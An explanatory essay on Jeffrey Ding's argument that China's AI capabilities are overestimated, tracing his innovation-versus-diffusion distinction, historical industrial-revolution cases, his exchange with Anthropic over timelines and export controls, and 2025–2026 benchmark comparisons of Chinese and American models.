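# Jeffrey Ding's argument that China's AI capabilities are overestimated

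## What Ding claims, and about what

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry and how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers. Since 2018 he has argued that Western debate overestimates China's strength in AI. He makes two claims. The frontier claim is that Chinese laboratories trailed American ones in building the most capable models because they lacked advanced chips, original research and top talent. The adoption claim is that China is weak at spreading AI through its economy, wherever the technology comes from. Ding has often made both claims together, but they rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

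Ding began a report on Chinese AI development in 2017, while he was a master's student at Oxford and an intern at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a new research group there. One source was a 500-page book on national AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank, which hardly any Western analyst had examined. He started emailing translated chapters to colleagues, he recalled in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. The emails grew into ChinAI, a weekly newsletter in which he translates Chinese articles, white papers and blog posts. Ding told The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, that his ideas about China's lag in adoption came mostly from Chinese authors writing about their own country. He went on to a doctorate at Oxford, a fellowship at Stanford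 and his present post, and in 2024 he published the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

### The view he opposes

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI with the ambition of leading the world. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) records that its targets for 2030 included a core AI industry with an output of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Many people abroad mistook the ambition for something China had already achieved. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding traced much of the overestimation to this moment, when prominent commentators spoke of a new Sputnik, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

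In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quoted this forecast the following year in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, published in Foreign Affairs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took up Schmidt's warning in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017). In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Schmidt wanted to "sound an alarm" over the prospect of China overtaking the United States "in applying AI in the decade ahead".

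Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it. The commission published its final report in March 2021. The commissioners warned that China was about to overtake the United States in producing new advances, citing counts of breakthrough papers and of investment in startups. Ding (2023) objected to this choice of evidence in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his written testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

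These opponents disagreed about where China's strength lies. A magazine version of Allison's essay, The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, includes the argument that an era of breakthroughs would favor the United States, while an era of implementation would favor China, which has more good data and more workers to clean it. Someone who holds that view could agree with Ding about the frontier but would disagree with him about adoption. Ding acknowledged to The Wire China that most people think China is better than the United States at putting technology to use, but he thought they were generalizing from a few striking successes, such as high-speed rail and mobile payments. In those cases the state could pay, or consumers could take up a cheap service without much expertise. A firm deciding whether to buy industrial software faces a high price and may lack the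 expertise to use it.

### Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity

Ding's case depends on AI being a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses across many industries, and needs further inventions in each before it yields its full benefit. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains in productivity came much later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly.

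If the gains come from use, a country's record of invention is a poor guide to how much it will gain. Ding therefore separates innovation capacity from diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and analysts usually gauge it by research spending, patents, publications and the standing of top universities. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread and adopt advances across its economy, wherever they were invented. The relevant indicators are how many ordinary businesses adopt a new tool, how closely universities work with industry, and how many competent engineers colleges train.

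Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when its capacity to spread innovations through its economy is far weaker than its capacity to produce them. His example is the Soviet Union after the Second World War, which had many excellent scientists but struggled to get their advances into the wider economy. Foreign analysts who looked mainly at Soviet science overestimated the Soviet Union. In a 2023 article that ChinaTalk excerpted, Ding predicts that a rising power with a diffusion deficit is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest.

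### The 2018 report and its index

*Deciphering China's AI Dream*, the report that first brought Ding wide attention, disputed four beliefs that he considered myths: that Chinese planning for AI began with the 2017 plan, that Beijing directs the whole effort from above, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses the ethics and safety of AI. To test whether China is winning, he built an "AI Potential Index", meant to approximate each country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. He divided AI development into four drivers, used one to three measures for each, averaged the measures within each driver, and then averaged the drivers with equal weights.

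| Driver | Measures (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in AI companies; equity funding for AI startups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
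| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

China thus scored about half as much as the United States and led only on data. The measure for data was crude. Ding had wanted each country's share of the world's data, could not find an American figure, and counted mobile phone users instead. He also tested a view held by Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the search company Baidu, that data would outweigh everything else. Ding multiplied the data scores by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and looked for the value at which the two countries tied:

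20*x* + 48.5/*x* = 5.5*x* + 124.6/*x*

The solution is *x* ≈ 2.29. Ding concluded that data would have to matter over four times as much as each other driver. The ratio is *x*², or about 5.2, which makes his point slightly stronger.

Ding called the index a first cut and trusted the relative sizes more than the exact numbers. Some of the inputs were changing fast. American AI companies received more than six times as much investment as Chinese ones over 2012–2016, but in 2017 Chinese startups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI startups and American startups 38%. A larger limitation, given what Ding later argued, is that none of the eight measures covers adoption, such as whether a hospital, factory or shop was using AI. The index compares the ingredients for developing AI, so it supports only the frontier claim, as of 2018.

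The report already contains the main elements of the frontier claim. Ding judged that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms but lagged in fundamental research, that China had about half as many AI experts as the United States, and that catching up in chips might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

### How the emphasis moved

In 2019 Ding was still mainly disputing how other people measured China's AI capabilities. He told Fortune that China's prowess was exaggerated, in an interview titled *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019). He complained that commentators pointed to China's lead in AI patents and papers without mentioning that foreign researchers cited American ones more often. He said they also assumed that China had a vast workforce of AI specialists, although there was no agreed standard for who counted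 as one. He discussed the 2017 plan and China's capabilities again that August in the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019).

About three years into the newsletter, Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that people who talk of an AI race rarely specify what the countries are racing for. His own answer was economic growth. He had begun to speak of "unsexy AI", and his example was a production line for knives, where cameras and image-recognition software could pick out faulty blades. He noted that leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. Reducing defects would never make the front page, but he considered it as important as facial recognition.

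By 2023 Ding was making both claims together. In the Asterisk interview he named overestimation as the chief misconception about Chinese AI. He began with the frontier, saying that Chinese laboratories had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He attributed part of the delay to commercial pressure, because the best laboratories at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet financial targets and could commit resources only after someone else had shown that an approach worked. He then discussed adoption and China's weakness in training ordinary engineers. In his Senate testimony that September, he put the diffusion deficit first and gave it most of the text. He then discussed the lag in language models, using material from an essay he had written for Foreign Affairs with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. His first recommendation to the senators was to "keep calm and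 avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities".

That advice came from a practical worry. In an interview with Costigan for the magazine ChinaFile, Ding recalled the Cold War "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist, though belief in it helped drive an arms race. He suspected that some officials in Washington privately agreed that assessments of China were inflated but found them useful for passing legislation.

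In his 2024 book, which is about adoption, Ding argues from past industrial revolutions that the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely became the leaders, and that education and training made the difference. He still held that China trailed at the frontier, however. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, an interview EIG published on December 19, 2024, he explained the "illusion" of the Foreign Affairs essay as the belief that China was poised to overtake the United States, and described China as "still very much a fast follower". A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that renewed debate about how far behind China was.

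From 2025, Ding put adoption first. He told Kuo, in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), that technological leadership depends less on who builds the most brilliant Silicon Valleys than on the channels between those places and the Iowa Cities. Ding grew up in Iowa City, a college town. In September he published a paper with the research organization RAND. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes two pictures of the competition. In the innovation sprint, the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human or greater abilities, wins within a few years and keeps a permanent lead. In the diffusion marathon, countries spread AI through their economies over decades, and there is no point at which one of them has won.

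Ding's argument began as a measurement of China, but by 2026 it was largely advice to the United States. He thinks the country is training for a sprint when it should be training for a marathon. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he associated the sprint with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and many others in American national security circles. He gave the Trump administration some credit for naming slow adoption as a bottleneck, but likened its remedies to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out.

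### Why one claim can fail while the other stands

Different evidence would count against each claim. A Chinese model as good as the best American one would count heavily against the frontier claim, but it would not show whether ordinary firms, such as a parts supplier in an inland province, use AI. Widespread and productive use of AI by Chinese firms would count against the adoption claim, even if those firms all used models a year behind the best.

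A country can do well on one test and poorly on the other because technology crosses borders and because the two tasks need different people. Ding cited an estimate that 93% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. A country can therefore do well with foreign inventions, and it can also invent a great deal but use little of it. Building a frontier model takes a few exceptional researchers and many chips, while fitting an existing model to the needs of thousands of businesses takes a broad supply of average engineers and customers with money to spend. China could build frontier models and still be short of those engineers and customers.

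The claims are compatible but in some tension. A diffusion deficit presupposes strong innovation, and in the testimony Ding credits China with high innovation capacity across science and technology as a whole. A few pages later he describes its language models as years behind, though this concerns only one field. Because the deficit is the gap between innovation and adoption, Chinese success at the frontier would not shrink it, and would widen it if adoption stayed the same.

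The claims are also not fully independent. Ding told the senators that the pioneer of a technology usually has a head start in adopting it, and that much of the know-how is hard to import. In the Asterisk interview, he said more specifically that Chinese companies did not have access at the time to the open-source methods that speed adoption. Good Chinese models that anyone could download would remove that obstacle, but not the shortage of engineers.

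### The limit Ding set

Near the start of his testimony, Ding limited its scope to economic competition, meaning the ability of states to exploit new technology and sustain faster growth than their rivals over the long run. He said the testimony had less bearing on military power, prestige and control over global supply chains, and acknowledged that analysts may be right to look first at innovation in those areas.

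This is a considerable concession, because several of his opponents were worried about exactly those things. The commission Schmidt chaired, for example, was on national security. Someone who expects the first artificial general intelligence to bring a decisive military advantage within a few years can accept everything Ding says about productivity and remain just as alarmed. The distinction between innovation and diffusion doesn't answer that person unless Ding also shows that AI will spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity did.

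Ding's partial reply is that armed forces also have to spread technology. He noted in his testimony that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it across its branches. He told Costigan that if military electrification is a guide, AI's largest effects on military power will take decades and will come through logistics, decryption, targeting and intelligence, all of which need a broad base of engineers. Economic growth also eventually pays for armies. But both replies concern effects over decades, so they are of little use in a crisis over next year's supply of chips.

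## Evidence from past industrial revolutions

Ding bases his view that adoption decides economic leadership on history. According to GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024), his 2024 book compares three industrial revolutions and supports the case studies with statistical analysis. He argues against the view that invention decides leadership, in which a country pulls ahead of its rivals by pioneering a new industry and dominating it while it is growing fast. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) found versions of this view in Beijing and Washington. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that disruptive innovations had remade the world, and American officials speak of owning the industries of the future.

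### Three industrial revolutions

Drawing on newer work by economic historians, Ding gives iron machinery more weight in the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, than the famous inventions in cotton textiles. British firms put iron machinery to use across the economy faster than French or Dutch firms did. Although Britain's rivals had better schools for expert scientists and engineers, Britain had more people with a working knowledge of machines, partly because mechanics' institutes and colleges taught applied mechanics to people outside the elite. Ding calls such institutions skill infrastructure, meaning the education and training that produce many ordinary engineers able to apply a technology.

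Ding's clearest case is American machine tools between about 1870 and 1914. A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, that cuts or shapes metal. Accurate machine tools let a factory make thousands of interchangeable copies of a part, so workers no longer had to file each one by hand until it fitted its neighbors. This method became known as the American system of manufactures.

American manufacturers took interchangeable parts from one trade to the next, including sewing machine and bicycle making, until almost every branch of industry used them. By 1907 the United States had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany, and it had overtaken Britain in productivity. Yet it did not build the most sophisticated machinery of the time, and other countries had better research centers. Germany was the leading exporter of advanced chemicals,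 which some political scientists consider the reason it could challenge Britain.

Ding's explanation is that Americans had built up mechanical engineering as a practical profession. Land-grant colleges, which the states financed with federal land, taught it across the country. Engineers at the leading institutions had close ties to entrepreneurs. Manufacturers also agreed on standards for screw threads and other components, so a bolt from one supplier fit a nut from another, and new adopters had less to work out alone. Something similar happened in chemistry, a field in which Germany was strong. American universities gave chemical engineers a common vocabulary, and Ding credits those engineers with raising productivity in industries as different as glass, food processing and oil refining.

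The horsepower figure is good evidence that American factories had adopted the machines, but weaker evidence that the colleges were the reason. American employers paid high wages and sold to a very large home market, and both gave them reason to mechanize regardless of what the colleges taught.

The third case is the information revolution. In the 1980s, Japanese firms won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and in a late-1980s poll more Americans named Japan than the Soviet Union as a national security concern. Japan reached about 90% of the American level of total factor productivity and then stalled. In an interview (Schneider and Hauser 2023), Ding attributed much of the stall to slow computerization. Japan had created centers of excellence at certain universities but trained too few ordinary software engineers. American universities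 were freer to develop computer science as a new discipline, and American employers could hire immigrants.

Ding acknowledged that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall. The effects of invention and adoption are also harder to separate in this case than in that of machine tools, because Americans had invented much of the computing technology themselves.

### The Soviet Union and electricity

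The Soviet Union, which Ding uses as a precedent for an overestimated rival, also fell behind in computerization. Its planners could concentrate resources on a mission like Sputnik but were much worse at getting computers into ordinary enterprises. At least some American analysts saw this weakness two decades before the Soviet collapse. In a 1969 report that Ding cites, the CIA noted that the Soviet Union lacked fast, almost biological processes for spreading innovations.

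The Soviet comparison applies only partly to China, because Ding blames central planning for much of the Soviet failure, while most Chinese firms compete in markets. For China he has to rely on other causes, mainly the shortage of ordinary engineers and the weak links between universities and companies.

Ding uses electricity to gauge how long a new technology can take to raise productivity. About four decades passed between the first dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, and a visible rise in US productivity. Most factory owners could not rearrange their plants until others had developed steam turbines, central generating stations and the utility companies that ran them.

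Ding suggested comparing technologies by the time between 1% of firms in an early-adopting industry using the technology and 50% of firms in the median industry using it. He told Schneider and Hauser that scholars who measured this for electricity and information technology found that the interval had shortened slightly but was still several decades. He added that in 2018, some years into the machine learning boom, fewer than 3% of American firms in a Census Bureau survey had adopted machine learning.

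Teddy Collins, a former DeepMind and White House employee who co-hosted the interview, objected that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a few skilled people at a few companies might be enough to bring it to nearly everyone. Ding conceded that his expectation that adoption would take multiple decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He wanted forecasters to give history more weight alongside what AI specialists see from inside the field, but did not claim that history was conclusive.

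### How far the cases carry over to AI

The machine-tool case is enough to refute the idea that a country must be the leading inventor to become the leading economy. The cases are weaker evidence for a forecast about AI, because they cover only three revolutions and a handful of countries, which also differed in wages, resources, population and much else. Ding also knew how each revolution had turned out when he decided that iron machinery mattered more than cotton, whereas a forecaster has to judge which technologies matter in advance. In 2003 a senior official at the US Commerce Department described the potential of nanotechnology as almost biblical. Twenty years later Ding remarked that no one talked about it anymore, though he suspected it was spreading unnoticed.

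China may also differ from the countries in the book. Ding compares advanced economies, where established firms and professions had old ways of working to defend. Some scholars think latecomers adopt new technology more easily because fewer established groups resist it. If they are right, China could do better at adopting AI than its supply of engineers suggests.

### Anthropic's timetable and Ding's reply

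The AI company Anthropic expects events to move much faster than electrification did. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios in which transformative AI has arrived by 2028. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China, and in the other, Chinese laboratories are nearly level.

Anthropic's first worry is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also fears a sudden military advantage, since a government could take "weeks, not years" to field a new model that can, for example, find software vulnerabilities. To illustrate the pace, Anthropic reports that after gaining access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

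Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to grow by itself. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and the company expects this cycle to speed up as AI models take over more of the research. It therefore wants the US government to tighten controls on chips soon.

Anthropic shares the short timetable of Ding's innovation sprint, but it rejects the idea of a finish line and lists domestic adoption among four fronts of the competition. It also warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

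Ding replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, issue 360 of his newsletter ChinAI. He first pointed out that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but the company was now writing about 2028. Ding said he had been hearing since 2017 that artificial general intelligence was two years away.

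Ding's main objection was to the phrase about weeks. He had studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly every time, and he also cited the slow electrification of armed forces. Anthropic had supported its claim by discussing how quickly weapons developers in the Ukraine war now work, but Ding thought people had exaggerated AI's role in drones there. He also doubted that China would be better at military adoption. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind the United States in efficiently using the same technologies, facilities and personnel for both military and industrial purposes.

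Ding and Anthropic are partly talking about different things. Ding's estimate of decades refers to reorganizing an economy or an army, whereas Anthropic's estimate of weeks refers to putting one new capability into service. A small, skilled agency could use a model to break into foreign networks even if the rest of its country had barely adopted AI, so the history of electricity is a poor guide to that case. Ding addresses this case in a footnote, where he grants that Chinese law might give the government early access to such a model but is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

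### Could AI break the historical pattern?

Ding allowed in the same essay that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development and spread. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as possible but not inevitable. As one measure of the trend, it reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025.

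The objection gained much stronger support in November 2026. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR compared the current pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from rising further (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

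The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 with other laboratories' models included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

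Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, a system's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If software efficiency used to grow at rate *s*, and compute continues to grow at its old rate *c*, doubling the combined rate requires software efficiency to grow at 2*s* + *c*, more than twice its old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

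Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so AI must multiply the researchers' labor by 4 to 9. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates roughly 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. Faster researchers build better models, which speed up the researchers again. A naive extrapolation of this loop gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

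Ding had already answered in May, before METR's assessment, that organizations change slowly even when the technology changes quickly. His example came from *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes an experiment at OpenAI where three engineers set out to build a software product with AI agents writing all the code. The engineers had to switch to designing the agents' working environment, specifying what they wanted and building feedback loops. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Ding argued that if three engineers at a leading AI company had to adjust this much, an entire economy or military will need a long time to adapt.

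The same account contains evidence against him. Lopopolo estimates that the team finished in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The engineers ended the Friday sessions by writing down their standards as rules and having agents do the cleaning. But they started from an empty repository, much like an industrialist who builds a new factory around electric motors. A bank with decades of old software has a harder job, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will carry over without similar investment.

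In each of Ding's historical cases, human engineers had to fit a general technology to one industry after another, and the country with enough of them won. If AI agents can do much of that work, ordinary engineers will no longer be the scarce input, but other obstacles would remain. Jordan Schneider, the interview's other host, read Ding a passage by the historian Elting Morison on ironworkers for whom steel threatened the habits and hierarchies of their trade. Ding answered that a general-purpose technology multiplies such resistance across every industry it touches. METR measured progress at a company whose employees are among the most skilled users of AI, so its findings are a poor guide to how fast a hospital will change. They are a good reason to doubt the figure of four decades, but a weaker reason to doubt that adoption will trail invention, because faster research could widen the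 gap if most organizations adopt technology no faster than before.

### Policy for a marathon

Most of Ding's September 2025 RAND paper sets out a national strategy for the diffusion marathon. In his 2024 essay, he had named some suitable measures, including more support for community colleges, centers where manufacturers can test new equipment, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a program whose specialists help firms adopt technology. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, keeps both the sprint and the marathon. He would score the marathon by net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm done by accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that adopted AI quickly but carelessly could fall behind.

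The timetable matters most for export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Ding has long doubted that the controls can keep AI from China, because no country in the earlier revolutions monopolized a foundational technology. His more distinctive argument, about time, is that the controls may speed up China's development of its own high-end chips and push suppliers to reorganize so that future controls can't reach them. Those drawbacks build up over years, while the benefit, a Chinese shortage of chips, comes early. If AI transforms national power by 2028, the shortage comes in time to help the United States and most of the drawbacks come too late to matter, but the controls look much worse if AI takes a decade or more.

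Ding adds that, on either timetable, tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, especially if governments come to rely on features built into chips to verify agreements. He accepts that the controls might be worthwhile despite this drawback, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

Anthropic disputes that the controls are driving China toward self-sufficiency. Beijing had started its big semiconductor programs years before the controls, and Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover only the next year or so, and Ding is worried about the 2030s. But Anthropic points out that companies need chips to run models for their customers as well as to train them. A shortage would therefore slow China's adoption of AI too, so controls could be effective even in a long competition,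 for as long as the shortage lasted. Ding's case against the controls depends heavily on how soon China can make enough good chips of its own.

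## Evidence from Chinese models, chips and research

Chinese laboratories already depended heavily on American chips when Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023). They examined 26 large AI models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. They looked for the most significant models, judging by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the computation used in training. They did not aim for a complete list, and they applied the criteria loosely. For example, one entry took only a few minutes to train on a single chip. For each model they recorded the developers, funding, training data, hardware, test results, rules for access and any discussion of ethics. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories.

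Developers had trained 17 of the models on chips from the American company Nvidia and three entirely on Chinese chips, and did not name a chipmaker for the other six. Some laboratories were also short of computing power. Huawei trained its PanGu-α model on 2,048 of its own Ascend processors, but stopped after using about 22% as much computation as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a slightly smaller model. Alibaba planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days and stopped after 35. Both models came out in April 2021, so the export controls of October 2022 can't explain either case. Other developers had enough computing power, including the server maker Inspur, which used about 12% more computation on its Yuan 1.0 model than OpenAI had used on GPT-3.

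Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models to be "not far behind" the best Western ones. They based this on the models' size and on English-language tests, where Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record. They acknowledged that size was a poor guide, because DeepMind researchers had shown that the amount of training data may matter as much.

### "Years, not months"

Two months later, in June 2023, Ding and Xiao gave a much harsher verdict in a Foreign Affairs essay written with Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They were answering people like Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster.

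Their first example of hype was WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced in 2021. Forbes was impressed that it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But WuDao 2.0 was a collection of separate models, so the total was a poor guide to what any one of them could do. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples, and early users found that the chatbot made mistakes in basic math and translation.

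Ding and his co-authors expected the lag to persist. Chinese researchers mostly reproduced and adjusted work published abroad, so their progress would slow if foreign progress did. Chinese chipmakers were several generations behind. Censorship was also hard to reconcile with models whose answers even their developers could not fully predict. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true, which is very difficult for anyone who collects text from the web.

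They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". They based this on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They acknowledged that Chinese AI development might eventually improve. Until then, they argued, the United States could regulate AI without giving up its lead, because the lead was large and Chinese developers already worked under much stricter rules.

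In the December 2024 EIG interview, Ding cited the 26 models as evidence that China had been "still pretty far behind", a harsher assessment than the study's. One likely reason is that the sample ended in November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

Later measurements support the June verdict that Chinese models trail American ones, but they show a smaller gap. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so even the widest gap was well under two years.

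### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such models four months earlier. R1 scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index. In a companion table from Epoch, OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 scored about 137 and its full o1 of December 2024 about 143. R1 was therefore roughly one to four months behind OpenAI. By the measure in Stanford University's annual AI Index, R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

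R1 also appeared cheap. DeepSeek developed it from an earlier model, V3, whose final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, according to DeepSeek's technical report. This figure assumed a rental price for the chips and left out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to comply with the first export controls.

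Epoch's estimates of training computation are a better basis for comparison than the dollar figure. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 with close to 90 times as much computation as DeepSeek used for R1. Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and scored about the same. It is an extreme case, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from February 2025, scored only slightly higher than R1 with roughly eight times the computation.

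R1 was strong evidence against the essay's expectation about censorship. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had also predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The evidence on chips was mixed, because a laboratory with limited hardware had come within months of the leader but had used American chips.

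R1 was less useful than its scores suggested. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues even wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one had used it for economically valuable work. They thought Chinese models had reached that point only that summer, with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

China did not keep closing the gap after R1. Four models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145 on Epoch's index, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The number of strong Chinese developers did grow. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025), which tests AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet when it came out in November. CAISI still placed it behind the leading American models, but took it as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector.

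### How large the gap is in 2026

By 2026 people mainly disagreed about whether China was months behind or had practically caught up, and much of that disagreement came from how they measured the gap.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

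*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI's method estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

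DeepSeek's own choice of tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests and fell far behind on several others:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 96% |
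| Student mathematics competition (public) | 96% | 99% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (restricted access) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (private) | 44% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CAISI's own selection) | 32% | 71% |

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top models as closing "almost completely", and Business Today reports an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap shrank from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

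Such percentages are hard to interpret. Stanford's 2025 edition took its comparison from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. That is a 3% lead, and under the usual formula for such ratings, K3 would win about 57% of votes between the two. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall below 2%, although neither model would have changed.

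Kimi K3 was the strongest evidence yet that China had caught up. Before its release, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third on an index of nine benchmarks, slightly behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

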